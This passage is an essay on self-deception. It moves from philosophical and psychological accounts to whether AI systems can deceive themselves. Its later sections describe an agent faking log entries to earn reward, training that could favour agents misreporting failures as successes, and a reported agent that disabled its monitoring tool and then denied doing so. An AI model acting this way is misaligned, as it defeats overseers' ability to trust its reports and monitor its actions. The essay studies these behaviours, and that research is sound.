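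Krstić objects more fundamentally that Mele has turned self-deception into a mistake. If I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia and tell you so, I mislead you but do not deceive you. On Mele's account, Sid similarly gives himself a false belief while thinking that it is true. Mele can reply that Sid's error is no accident, because his desire produced it. But Krstić uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between accidents and mistakes. If I aim at my donkey and yours steps in the way, I shoot yours by accident. If I take your donkey for mine and shoot it deliberately, I shoot it by mistake. Sid's desire explains why he believes that Roz loves him, so the belief is no accident, but he is still mistaken about what her behaviour shows.

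### Krstić's misleading functions

Krstić's own account starts with animals. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, then eat the males that respond. A female need not intend to mislead the males. She signals because food tends to arrive when she does. But the signal's function is still to mislead, because selection favoured it for its success in misleading males.

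People can deceive others in the same way. Some women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of the plant belladonna to widen their pupils, which made them look more attractive. Krstić argues that this worked by giving a false impression of sexual interest. The women wanted to look attractive but did not know how the effect worked, so they could not have intended to mislead anyone.

Krstić applies this idea to self-deception. A person deceives themselves about p when three conditions hold:

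1. They do something because of a desire, emotion or interest, or as part of a strategy that need not be conscious.
2. The function of that behaviour in that situation is to mislead.
3. As a result, it misleads them about p.

Sid explains away Roz's refusals because he wants her to love him. Krstić says that the function of such rationalising is to mislead. It fulfils that function when it misleads Sid, so he is deceiving himself rather than merely making a mistake. This avoids both paradoxes because Sid need not plan to deceive himself or believe that Roz doesn't love him.

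It is hard to show that the behaviour's function is to mislead. Krstić calls this fairly uncontroversial for rationalisations, but Mele could reply that their function is to reduce distress, with false belief as a side effect. Krstić would instead call the reduced distress a result, just as he says that the heart's function is to beat and the circulation of blood is a beneficial result. Whether an effect is a function or a result depends on why selection, or some similar process, favoured the behaviour, and we can't learn that from Sid's story. Krstić also admits that the function is unclear in other cases, such as a man who ignores signs that his wife married him for his money. The man might be avoiding something unpleasant without doing anything whose function is to mislead.

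Mele and Krstić could therefore agree about everything that happens in Sid's mind and still disagree about whether misleading is the function of his thinking. Davidson disagrees with both about what is in Sid's mind, since he thinks Sid also believes the truth. Experiments have a better chance of testing Davidson's claim than of settling the dispute between Mele and Krstić.

### Not recognising one's own voice

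In *Self-deception*, Gur and Sackeim (1979) set out to show that people can hold two contradictory beliefs. They counted someone as self-deceived only if the person held both beliefs at once, was unaware of one, and had a motive for being unaware of it.

In each of two experiments, 60 undergraduates tried to identify recorded voices, including their own. In the first, when students misidentified a voice, other measures indicated that they had recognised it at some level. Mele gives the example of changes in the skin's electrical response, which usually accompany recognition. The second experiment tested whether the errors were motivated. Before listening, some students experienced success and others failure. Those who had failed missed their own voice more often, and those who had succeeded misidentified other people's voices more often.

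The result depends on whether a skin response shows belief. Mele suggests that the body may react to a familiar voice before the person has formed any belief about whose voice it is. *Voice recognition and self-deception* (Gibbins and Douglas, 1985) reports almost the same results with voices that were not the listener's own. The skin response might therefore show only that the voice was familiar, which is consistent with the listener believing it was not their own. The effect of success and failure suggests that a motive influenced what people said, but it does not show that they also believed the opposite.

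### Cold water and healthy hearts

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Between the two trials, they told some students that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was associated with a long life, and others that tolerating it for less time was. The students' tolerance shifted towards whatever they believed was the healthy sign, even though changing their behaviour could not change the condition of their hearts.

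According to the Stanford University News Service, most students denied consciously trying to change the result, and the few who admitted it were less confident in the diagnosis. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of those who denied it believed both that they had tried and that they had not.

Mele accepts that the students tried and that their denials were sincere, but not that they believed they had tried. People do not always know why they act. He imagines Ann, who enrols in law school because she wants her parents' love but believes she is enrolling only because she wants to be a lawyer. Saying that she also secretly believes the truth about her motive would add nothing to the explanation. Similarly, a wish for good news could make cold water seem more bearable without the student forming any belief about the cause.

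Pain may make this kind of mistake easy. Quattrone and Tversky suggest that people think they cannot control their pain threshold, so they do not suspect that they have shifted it themselves. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, propose more generally that people can deceive themselves about what their behaviour reveals only if the situation is vague enough for them to treat something they did as something they merely observed.

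In *Self-deception as self-signalling*, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010) reply to Mele that whatever shifted the students' tolerance must have registered both their natural tolerance and the false one. This seems too strong, because a student who wants to hold out longer only needs to resist pulling the arm out, and does not need to know when they would otherwise have done so. Even if some process registered both levels, registering something is not the same as believing it, as with the skin responses.

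Tversky later described self-deception as more like a cover-up, in which information fails to get through, than a direct contradiction between two beliefs. He said the mind may be a little like a company whose accounting department does not pass all the essential information to the production department.

### Paying people to be honest

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec studied self-deception that costs people money. They showed 85 Princeton students 100 Korean characters, which none of the students knew, and asked whether each character looked more male or female. An answer counted as right if it matched what most people in an earlier group had said, and each right answer earned two cents.

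The students then saw the same characters in a different order. This time, they guessed whether each character would look male or female before it appeared, then classified it once they could see it. They earned two cents for each correct guess and each correct classification but received no feedback until the end. The three best performers in each condition could also win $40, based on the accuracy of their classifications in one condition and of their guesses in the other.

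Suppose a student guesses "male" and then sees a character that she had previously called female. If she now calls it male, her guess seems right. But the answer key has not changed, so she has only made her classification less likely to be correct. The researchers counted how often students reversed their original classification in each direction:

| | $40 for classifications | $40 for guesses |
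|---|---|---|
| Reversed it to agree with the guess | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| Reversed it to disagree with the guess | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Difference | 6.6 points | 14.8 points |

If students had simply been inconsistent, the first two rows should have been about equal. The difference was larger when the bonus rewarded guesses, which suggests that students changed their answers because they wanted good news. In that condition, 73% of students showed a statistically significant bias towards their guesses, compared with 53% in the other condition. The 30 most biased students were the most accurate group at first, classifying 66.2% correctly, but their accuracy fell to 62.8% in the second round.

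The researchers explain this with a model in which one part of the mind chooses what to say and another draws conclusions from it. Suppose the student who guessed "male" can tell, at some level, that the character looks female. Let c be the value of a correct classification, a the value of a correct guess, and λ the weight she gives to good news. Calling the character female gains her c, but it also tells her that her guess was certainly wrong. If she always confirms her guesses and knows that she does, calling it male tells her nothing, so she can still give her guess a probability of 1/2. She will therefore call it male if

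λ × a × 1/2 > c, or λ > 2c/a.

A larger reward for guesses makes this more likely, and a larger reward for classifications makes it less likely, as in the experiment. The model also explains why people might say comforting things that they do not believe. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a doctoral student who had made little progress in about six years and announced that she would finish her dissertation within a year. When a friend laughed and said she would never finish it, she threw a glass of sherry in his face. She may not have found her own promise convincing, but she would have found it easy to believe an admission that she would not finish.

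The students' confidence ratings fit this idea. The 20 moderately biased students became more confident after confirming a guess, but the 30 most biased students did not. The most biased students confirmed their guesses about 76% of the time, far too often for a random sequence, and may have suspected that something was wrong. They also confirmed their guesses quickly, which the researchers interpret as suppressing the evidence rather than re-examining it.

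This experiment is the best evidence that a wish for good news can change people's answers even when it costs them money. It does not clearly show that anyone held two contradictory beliefs at once, because the evidence for each belief comes from different students. The moderately biased students seem to have believed their new answers, but there is no evidence that they still believed the old ones. The most biased students may well have kept their original opinions, but then they probably did not believe what they said. Some may also have misunderstood the task and thought agreeing with their own guesses would help them win.

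### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception evolved because it makes people better at deceiving others. A liar who knows the truth may give the lie away with shifty eyes, sweaty palms or a croaky voice. Someone who is no longer conscious of the truth can say the same false thing without being nervous.

Trivers adopted Gur and Sackeim's definition, which requires two contradictory beliefs. Mele points out that this weakens Trivers's proposal, because if an unconscious belief can change the skin's electrical response, it might also make a deceiver sweat. Someone who believed only the falsehood would be more convincing, so Trivers's reasoning fits Mele's account better than the definition he adopted.

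Two experiments by the economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele, published in 2019, support the proposal. The researchers gave nearly 700 people a difficult test and told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. That half became more overconfident, even in their private estimates. The researchers also used partly random feedback to change people's confidence, and those who became more confident were more persuasive.

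These results show that a chance to persuade others can inflate people's opinions of themselves, and that confidence can help them persuade. They do not show that self-deception evolved for this purpose. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest another origin. Long projects such as a dissertation bring no outside reward for years, so people have to reward themselves for progress. The part of the mind that gives the reward is harder to corrupt if it judges only by actions and has no access to private motives. But the rest of the mind can still fool it by acting as if things were going well. Some self-deception seems to benefit nobody. Krstić mentions parents who convince themselves that they caused their child's death, although the child died of leukaemia.

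### Separation without a motive

A stroke patient described by Mijović-Prelec and Prelec comes closest to showing two contradictory beliefs. He seemed unaware of anything on his left. In one test he had to say whether a target was present. When it was on his left, he said there was none, but he answered much faster than when no target was present. The researchers infer that he had noticed the target and knew he didn't need to search elsewhere, which contradicts what he said. One could reply, as Mele does about skin responses, that detecting a target might stop a search without producing a belief. The stroke may also explain the mismatch between what he detected and what he said, without any motive.

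Surgery can cause a similar separation. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken's claw on his right and a snowy scene on his left. Each half of the brain receives images from the opposite side, so the claw reached the left half and the snow reached the right. When the patient then pointed to related pictures, his right hand, which the left half controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel.

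The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, had no information about the snow. When the researchers asked him to explain his choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. This is confabulation, which means giving a false or unfounded explanation without realising that one has made it up. If the right half treated the snow as the reason for choosing the shovel, the two halves had a hidden inconsistency. The patient may have wanted to give a sensible answer, but the surgery, not that wish, had kept information about the snow from the left half.

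This case shows that to identify self-deception, an observer has to know why information in one part of a mind did not reach the part that spoke, and what produced the false statement. Finding the information in one part and a confident false statement from another is not enough.

Some conditions resemble self-deception but differ in the evidence a person has. In wishful thinking, as Van Leeuwen describes it, someone believes what they want to be true but typically has no compelling evidence against it. In wilful ignorance, they avoid situations that might provide such evidence. The five conditions in the table are easier to tell apart, although one person can be in several of them at once.

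| Condition | Relevant information | What the person believes | Cause or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The person lacks it. | Nothing either way | No motive needed |
| Compartmentalisation | The person has it but does not bring it to bear on some other belief. | Beliefs that may conflict | Any cause, including surgery or the way memory works |
| Confabulation | The person lacks the real explanation or cannot reach it. | A false or unfounded explanation | Fills a gap, with no aim of misleading anyone |
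| Self-deception | The person usually has evidence against the belief. | Something false or unwarranted | A motive, or behaviour whose function is to mislead |
| Lying | The person takes the claim to be false. | Not what they assert | Usually an intention to make someone else believe the claim |

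## Whether an AI system can deceive itself

The main accounts of human self-deception differ on what an AI system would need to deceive itself. Davidson's account requires two contradictory beliefs and an intention to mislead oneself. Mele's requires a motive that biases how one treats the evidence, and Krstić's requires behaviour whose function is to mislead.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a definition of belief from Ward and colleagues. Under this definition, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it has observed that the claim is true, and would act differently if it observed that the claim was false. An agent therefore can't believe a claim and its denial at the same time, which makes Davidson's test impossible to pass. But this definition treats the agent as a single unit. If beliefs can belong to parts of an agent, as the working definition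 allows, one part may hold a false belief because another part benefits from it.

### A part that gains by misleading another

Demski and Garrabrant, of the research institute MIRI, sketched an agent with two subsystems in *Subsystem Alignment* (2018). One aims only at accurate beliefs. The other pursues the agent's goals and uses the first one's beliefs to track its own progress. If the goal-seeking subsystem becomes much more capable than the first, it may start trying to deceive it.

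The server system could have the same flaw. Suppose developers add a maintenance agent and give it a point whenever the log agent believes that a server has restarted. The maintenance agent can restart the server, which takes five minutes, or type a false entry into the log, which takes a second. The log agent starts with a credence of 0.3 that the server has restarted. A real restart always leaves an entry, and otherwise an entry appears by mistake 2% of the time. When the log agent finds an entry, its credence should rise to

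0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 0.96.

The trick works because the maintenance agent has a goal, can change the evidence that the log agent reads, and gets as much reward from a false belief as from a true one. It also requires that the log agent not know who typed the entry. If it knew that the maintenance agent had, it would learn nothing from the entry, and its credence would stay at 0.3. Demski and Garrabrant called their own design unrealistic because it treats the subsystems as separate agents with their own goals. Rohin Shah, commenting on *Subsystem Alignment*, thought the bigger issue was that the accuracy-seeking part could not observe the agent's actions.

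Shah also doubted that subsystems need long-term goals that would bring them into conflict. When he writes a blog post, he tries to write a good post without thinking about his wider goals. Yet he doesn't recheck every word, perhaps because the task has a time limit or because he sticks to strategies he has used before. A subsystem could have similar limits.

Garrabrant told another reader in the comments that an accuracy-seeking part might go wrong by accepting a small loss of accuracy to gain control, then using that control to make the world more predictable. He added that he found all this "pretty unrealistic", which is close to Shah's view. In a separate exchange, David Manheim instead attributed the problem to the main system's inability to pass its full goal to a subsystem, which he said causes trouble whether or not the subsystem is clever.

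The server example supports Manheim on this point. A maintenance agent with a ten-second limit and no long-term plans would still type the false entry, and the limit would even rule out the honest option. But restricting its actions, which Shah also suggested, would work, because the agent could not fake the entry without permission to write to the log. Demski and Garrabrant accept that engineers may be able to solve the problem for subsystems they design themselves. They worry more about training, which searches a huge range of possible systems and may find one whose parts have goals that nobody chose.

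Even if the maintenance agent succeeds, "self-deception" is a poor name for what it does, because it misleads the log agent without being misled itself. Krstić made the same objection to dividing a human mind into deceiver and victim. A closer match to self-deception would be a single model that reasons its way to a false conclusion because something other than the evidence favoured that conclusion.

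### Reasoning towards a chosen answer

Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when someone reasons towards a conclusion they already have in mind. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for something similar in three small models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favoured one option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a formatting tag that marked one choice as correct. Mirtaheri and Belkin labelled the reasoning "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "aligned" if it chose that option with or without the hint, and "resistant" if it kept a different answer despite the hint.

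They kept only cases in which the written reasoning did not mention the hint, and trained probes to recognise the motivated ones from the model's internal activity. Before a model had written any reasoning, the probes separated motivated cases from all the others with scores of 65% to 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. These early probes distinguished motivated answers from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading all the reasoning. Probes that used the activity at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, though by a smaller margin for Llama than for the other two models.

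The split-brain patient who explained the shovel without any information about the snow also left out what had influenced his choice, but the hint experiment is further from self-deception. An expert's opinion is evidence, so following it can be reasonable, even if the model should have mentioned it. The hints pointed to every option in turn, so some switches may have corrected a mistake. "Motivated" here means only that the hint changed the answer, and the models had no obvious stake in the result. Mirtaheri and Belkin don't know which features their probes rely on. A probe might partly detect that a question is hard, since a model is presumably easier to sway when it is unsure.

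Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, came closer to supplying a motive for self-deception. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B by rewarding a particular kind of choice, such as recommending a smaller payment now over a larger one later. They gave the models instructions that favoured the opposite choice and asked them to reason through those instructions. As training went on, the models followed the instructions less often and increasingly reinterpreted them to support the trained choice. Models trained to play safe found reasons for caution when the instructions favoured risk, and the reverse happened with models trained to take risks.

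Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale. Its scores were within one point of a researcher's in 46 of 50 cases.

Mele's account is the easiest to check against these results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he originally gave four conditions and later added the last two in this table.

| Mele's condition | Howe and Carroll's models |
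|---|---|
| The belief is false. | Unclear, because the conclusion is a recommendation and not a factual claim. |
| A motive biases the treatment of evidence. | A trained preference biases the reading of the instructions. |
| This bias causes the belief. | Not shown. The model may have settled on its answer before it reasoned. |
| The evidence favours the opposite. | The instructions do. |
| The person consciously believes there is a significant chance that the claim is false. | Unknown |
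| The belief comes from critical reasoning that the person wrongly thinks is properly directed. | The reasoning can look careful, but nobody knows how the model regards it. |

Krstić's account fits less well. The contrary instructions appeared only after training, so training cannot have favoured the twisted reasoning for misleading anyone. The reasoning looks more like a side effect of a strong preference.

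### How training could reward a sincere mistake

Training might give self-deception a function in another way. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies Trivers's theory to AI systems that can assert only what they believe. Such a system could still mislead people if it had false beliefs about its own actions.

Suppose an agent has failed at a task. It scores 0 points if it admits the failure. If it reports success, it gains 1 point when a lie detector stays silent and loses 3 points when the detector goes off. The detector flags 80% of lies but only 5% of sincere mistakes.

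| What the agent does | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Admits the failure | 0 |
| Lies about it | 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 |
| Wrongly believes that it succeeded, and says so | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 |

With these invented figures, training would favour an agent that misreads its own results over both an honest agent and a liar. If the misreading became common because it misled people, its function would be to mislead, and it would mislead the agent too. That would meet Krstić's conditions without any intention or second belief. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* supports the idea with an evolutionary argument rather than an experiment on AI systems.

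### What a later answer reveals

To show that a model has deceived itself or anyone else, researchers need to know what it believed when it gave the false answer. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to find this out with easier follow-up questions. They gave 16 models lists of who could contact whom, with up to 80 people in a list. In one example, Lucy can contact Brenda, Brenda can contact Brandon, and Anna can contact Alice. Lucy cannot reach Alice, because nothing links Brandon to Anna.

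After a question about a broken chain like this one, Wu and colleagues asked about a shorter part of the chain that included the same gap. If a model got the long question wrong but the short one right, they counted its wrong answer as something it believed to be false. They took the idea from psychology, where simple questions are more likely to reveal what people really believe.

Their other measure compares accuracy on complete and broken chains of the same length. If a model answers 90% of complete chains and 60% of broken ones correctly, the simplest version of the score is ln(0.9 / 0.6) ≈ 0.41. Wu and colleagues interpret a positive score as a hidden tendency to invent links. For most models, both measures rose as the lists grew longer, and models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. Wu and colleagues accept that neither measure is enough alone, since guessing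 could explain the contradictions and an honest mistake could explain the bias, but they argue that the two together are strong evidence of deception.

But a model with no hidden goal could score high on both because it loses track of long lists. If it treats a chain as complete unless it detects a gap, it will wrongly answer that Lucy can reach Alice, then detect the gap when the question is shorter.

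Shkolnikov (2026) makes a more general criticism in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. The follow-up question changes the text in the model's context, so the second answer shows what the model favours after reading an easier question, not what it believed before. To demonstrate the problem, Shkolnikov told two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so each model was in the same state every time and could not have made different choices in different runs. Yet when asked later which option they had chosen, the models named various options. When the prompt instead gave them a secret choice, they assigned it a probability of about 99.9%. Their explanations were no better as evidence, because the models gave reasons for whichever option they had named.

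This argument is decisive for the secret choice, which did not exist before the later question. It is less decisive for the contact lists, because the relevant facts were in the context from the start, but Wu and colleagues have not shown that the model had used those facts to find the gap before giving its first answer.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under normal questioning, and changed its answer only when given convincing evidence or prompts designed to break its instructions. When the prompt instead gave it an implausible role, such as a secret agent lying to the President, it almost always identified itself as Gemini once invited to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues conclude that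 the Qwen prompt seems to have changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said it was Qwen.

The paper considers whether Gemini was just obeying the prompt, and rejects this because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. This doesn't quite settle the question. A model told to pretend can stop when someone says the game is over, but telling a model that it *is* Qwen gives it no pretense to drop. It would help to know whether Gemini also acted as Qwen when its identity mattered for a task, such as choosing which company's technical manual applied to it.

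### An agent that denies what it did

According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a monitoring tool from a program and then told the user it had not. The company had no "satisfying explanation" for this behaviour. A denial like this could have several causes.

The agent may be lying, in which case it still treats the removal as a fact when it plans its work. It may have lost the record because compaction dropped that step from its context. An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so if the text is gone and there are no notes, it can't remember the removal. The record may also still be in the context, but the question doesn't prompt the agent to use it, as when Lucille couldn't name the von Trapp child until someone suggested Gretl. Or the agent may have the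 full record in its context and misread it because training rewarded it for clean reports, and only this case would be self-deception.

Asking the agent whether it lied won't settle whether it did. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar faults on 17% to 27% of the study's questions. Lie detectors are not reliable enough either. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that described a hidden behaviour in their reasoning and denied it in their answers. Detectors that did not read the reasoning had typical accuracies of 0.50 to 0.65 on these models, where guessing gives 0.5. On models that were lying because of a prompt, they reached 0.81 to 0.85. A detector's failure to find a lie would therefore be poor evidence that the agent was sincere.

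Giving the agent a task that depends on the disputed fact is more informative. Cooney and colleagues did this with models they had trained to use a person's gender when giving advice while denying that they knew it. On new prompts that only encouraged this behaviour, the models still showed it 60% to 78% of the time. In the monitoring case, a developer could restart the agent from just before the question and ask it to fetch the monitor's latest alerts.

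| Explanation | Record of the removal | When asked to fetch the alerts | What should end the denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | In the context | The agent reinstalls the monitor, or looks elsewhere. | Learning that the user can already see every change |
| Lost record | Missing | The agent tries to use the missing monitor. | Restoring the record |
| Separate fragment | In the context | The agent may reinstall the monitor, because the job can bring the record into use. | A different wording or a reminder |
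| Self-deception | In the context | The agent tries to use the missing monitor. | Training the model again without the reward for clean reports |

Each test needs many runs, because a single denial may be due to chance. Shkolnikov found that random sampling could produce a false answer even when the model gave the true one a higher probability.

The test of lying can follow Shkolnikov's experiments, in which a manager asked a simulated trading agent about its use of inside information. Gemma's preference for concealing the truth was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not already know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The effect was much larger for some wordings of the question than for others, so a test should use several wordings. The agent being tested should also be told only that the user has a full list of changes. Mentioning the monitor would remind the agent of what it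 had done, and an agent with a separate fragment might then also stop denying it.

A trained habit could produce the same words as a lie. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened, with no idea what its owner believes. An agent might have learned to end every job by saying that nothing is missing. It would still reinstall the monitor before fetching the alerts, but it would probably keep denying the removal to a user who could see every change.

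Self-deception and a separate fragment are the hardest pair to tell apart because they differ mainly in why the model doesn't use the record. To distinguish them, developers would have to train two versions of the model, identical except for the reward, and see whether only the rewarded one misreads the record. This would be expensive, but no comparable test is possible with people, because the same person can't be raised both with and without a motive.

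### How far the comparison with people goes

Krstić's account of human self-deception is the most useful one for AI systems, because a trained system's behaviour can have a function even if the system has no desires. An AI system could in principle deceive itself in this sense. The experiments described above show parts of the process, such as explanations that leave out what influenced an answer and a trained preference that biases reasoning. None shows a model forming a false belief because training favoured being misled.

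Motive is the weakest part of the comparison with human self-deception. Sid's wish that Roz loved him would also make him happy to hear from her and sorry to see her with her boyfriend, so we have reasons to believe he has the wish apart from his mistaken belief that she loves him. A reward used to train a model may not give the model any such wish. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* (Africa and Pfau, 2026) observes that models which oversell their work seem abashed when someone points it out, and then do it again as if they had forgotten. Africa and Pfau would expect a person to become defensive or cover it up.

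Africa and Pfau also trained some models on wrong guesses the models had made about bloggers' gender, and others on right guesses. The two had almost the same effect on unrelated tests of honesty. In 34 cases where the model had argued persuasively for the wrong gender, a probe identified the correct one 74% of the time from the model's activity before it began to reason. Training on these cases only slightly increased other kinds of dishonesty. So a model can contain information that contradicts its answer without any general aim to deceive.

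Continuity is another difference. An AI agent could mislead its later self, as the prankster Ike did with his diary, by writing "monitor intact" in its notes shortly before compaction removes the rest of its context. Ike remains one person, so it makes sense to say that he deceived himself. But the instance that reads the notes may be a new one, sharing only its weights and that text with the instance that wrote them. In that case, one could equally say that one agent deceived another.

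People can easily mistake disagreement among copies of an AI agent for conflicting beliefs within a single copy. If a developer restarts an agent a hundred times from one saved state, and 70 copies deny removing a monitor while 30 admit it, each copy may still hold only one of those beliefs.

Developers can also read an agent's whole context and restore a missing line. An agent that had only lost the record should then correct itself at once. The businesswoman with the failing company had her balance sheets in front of her and explained them away. An agent would be much more like her if it explained away its own log and kept trying to use a monitor that the log showed it had removed.
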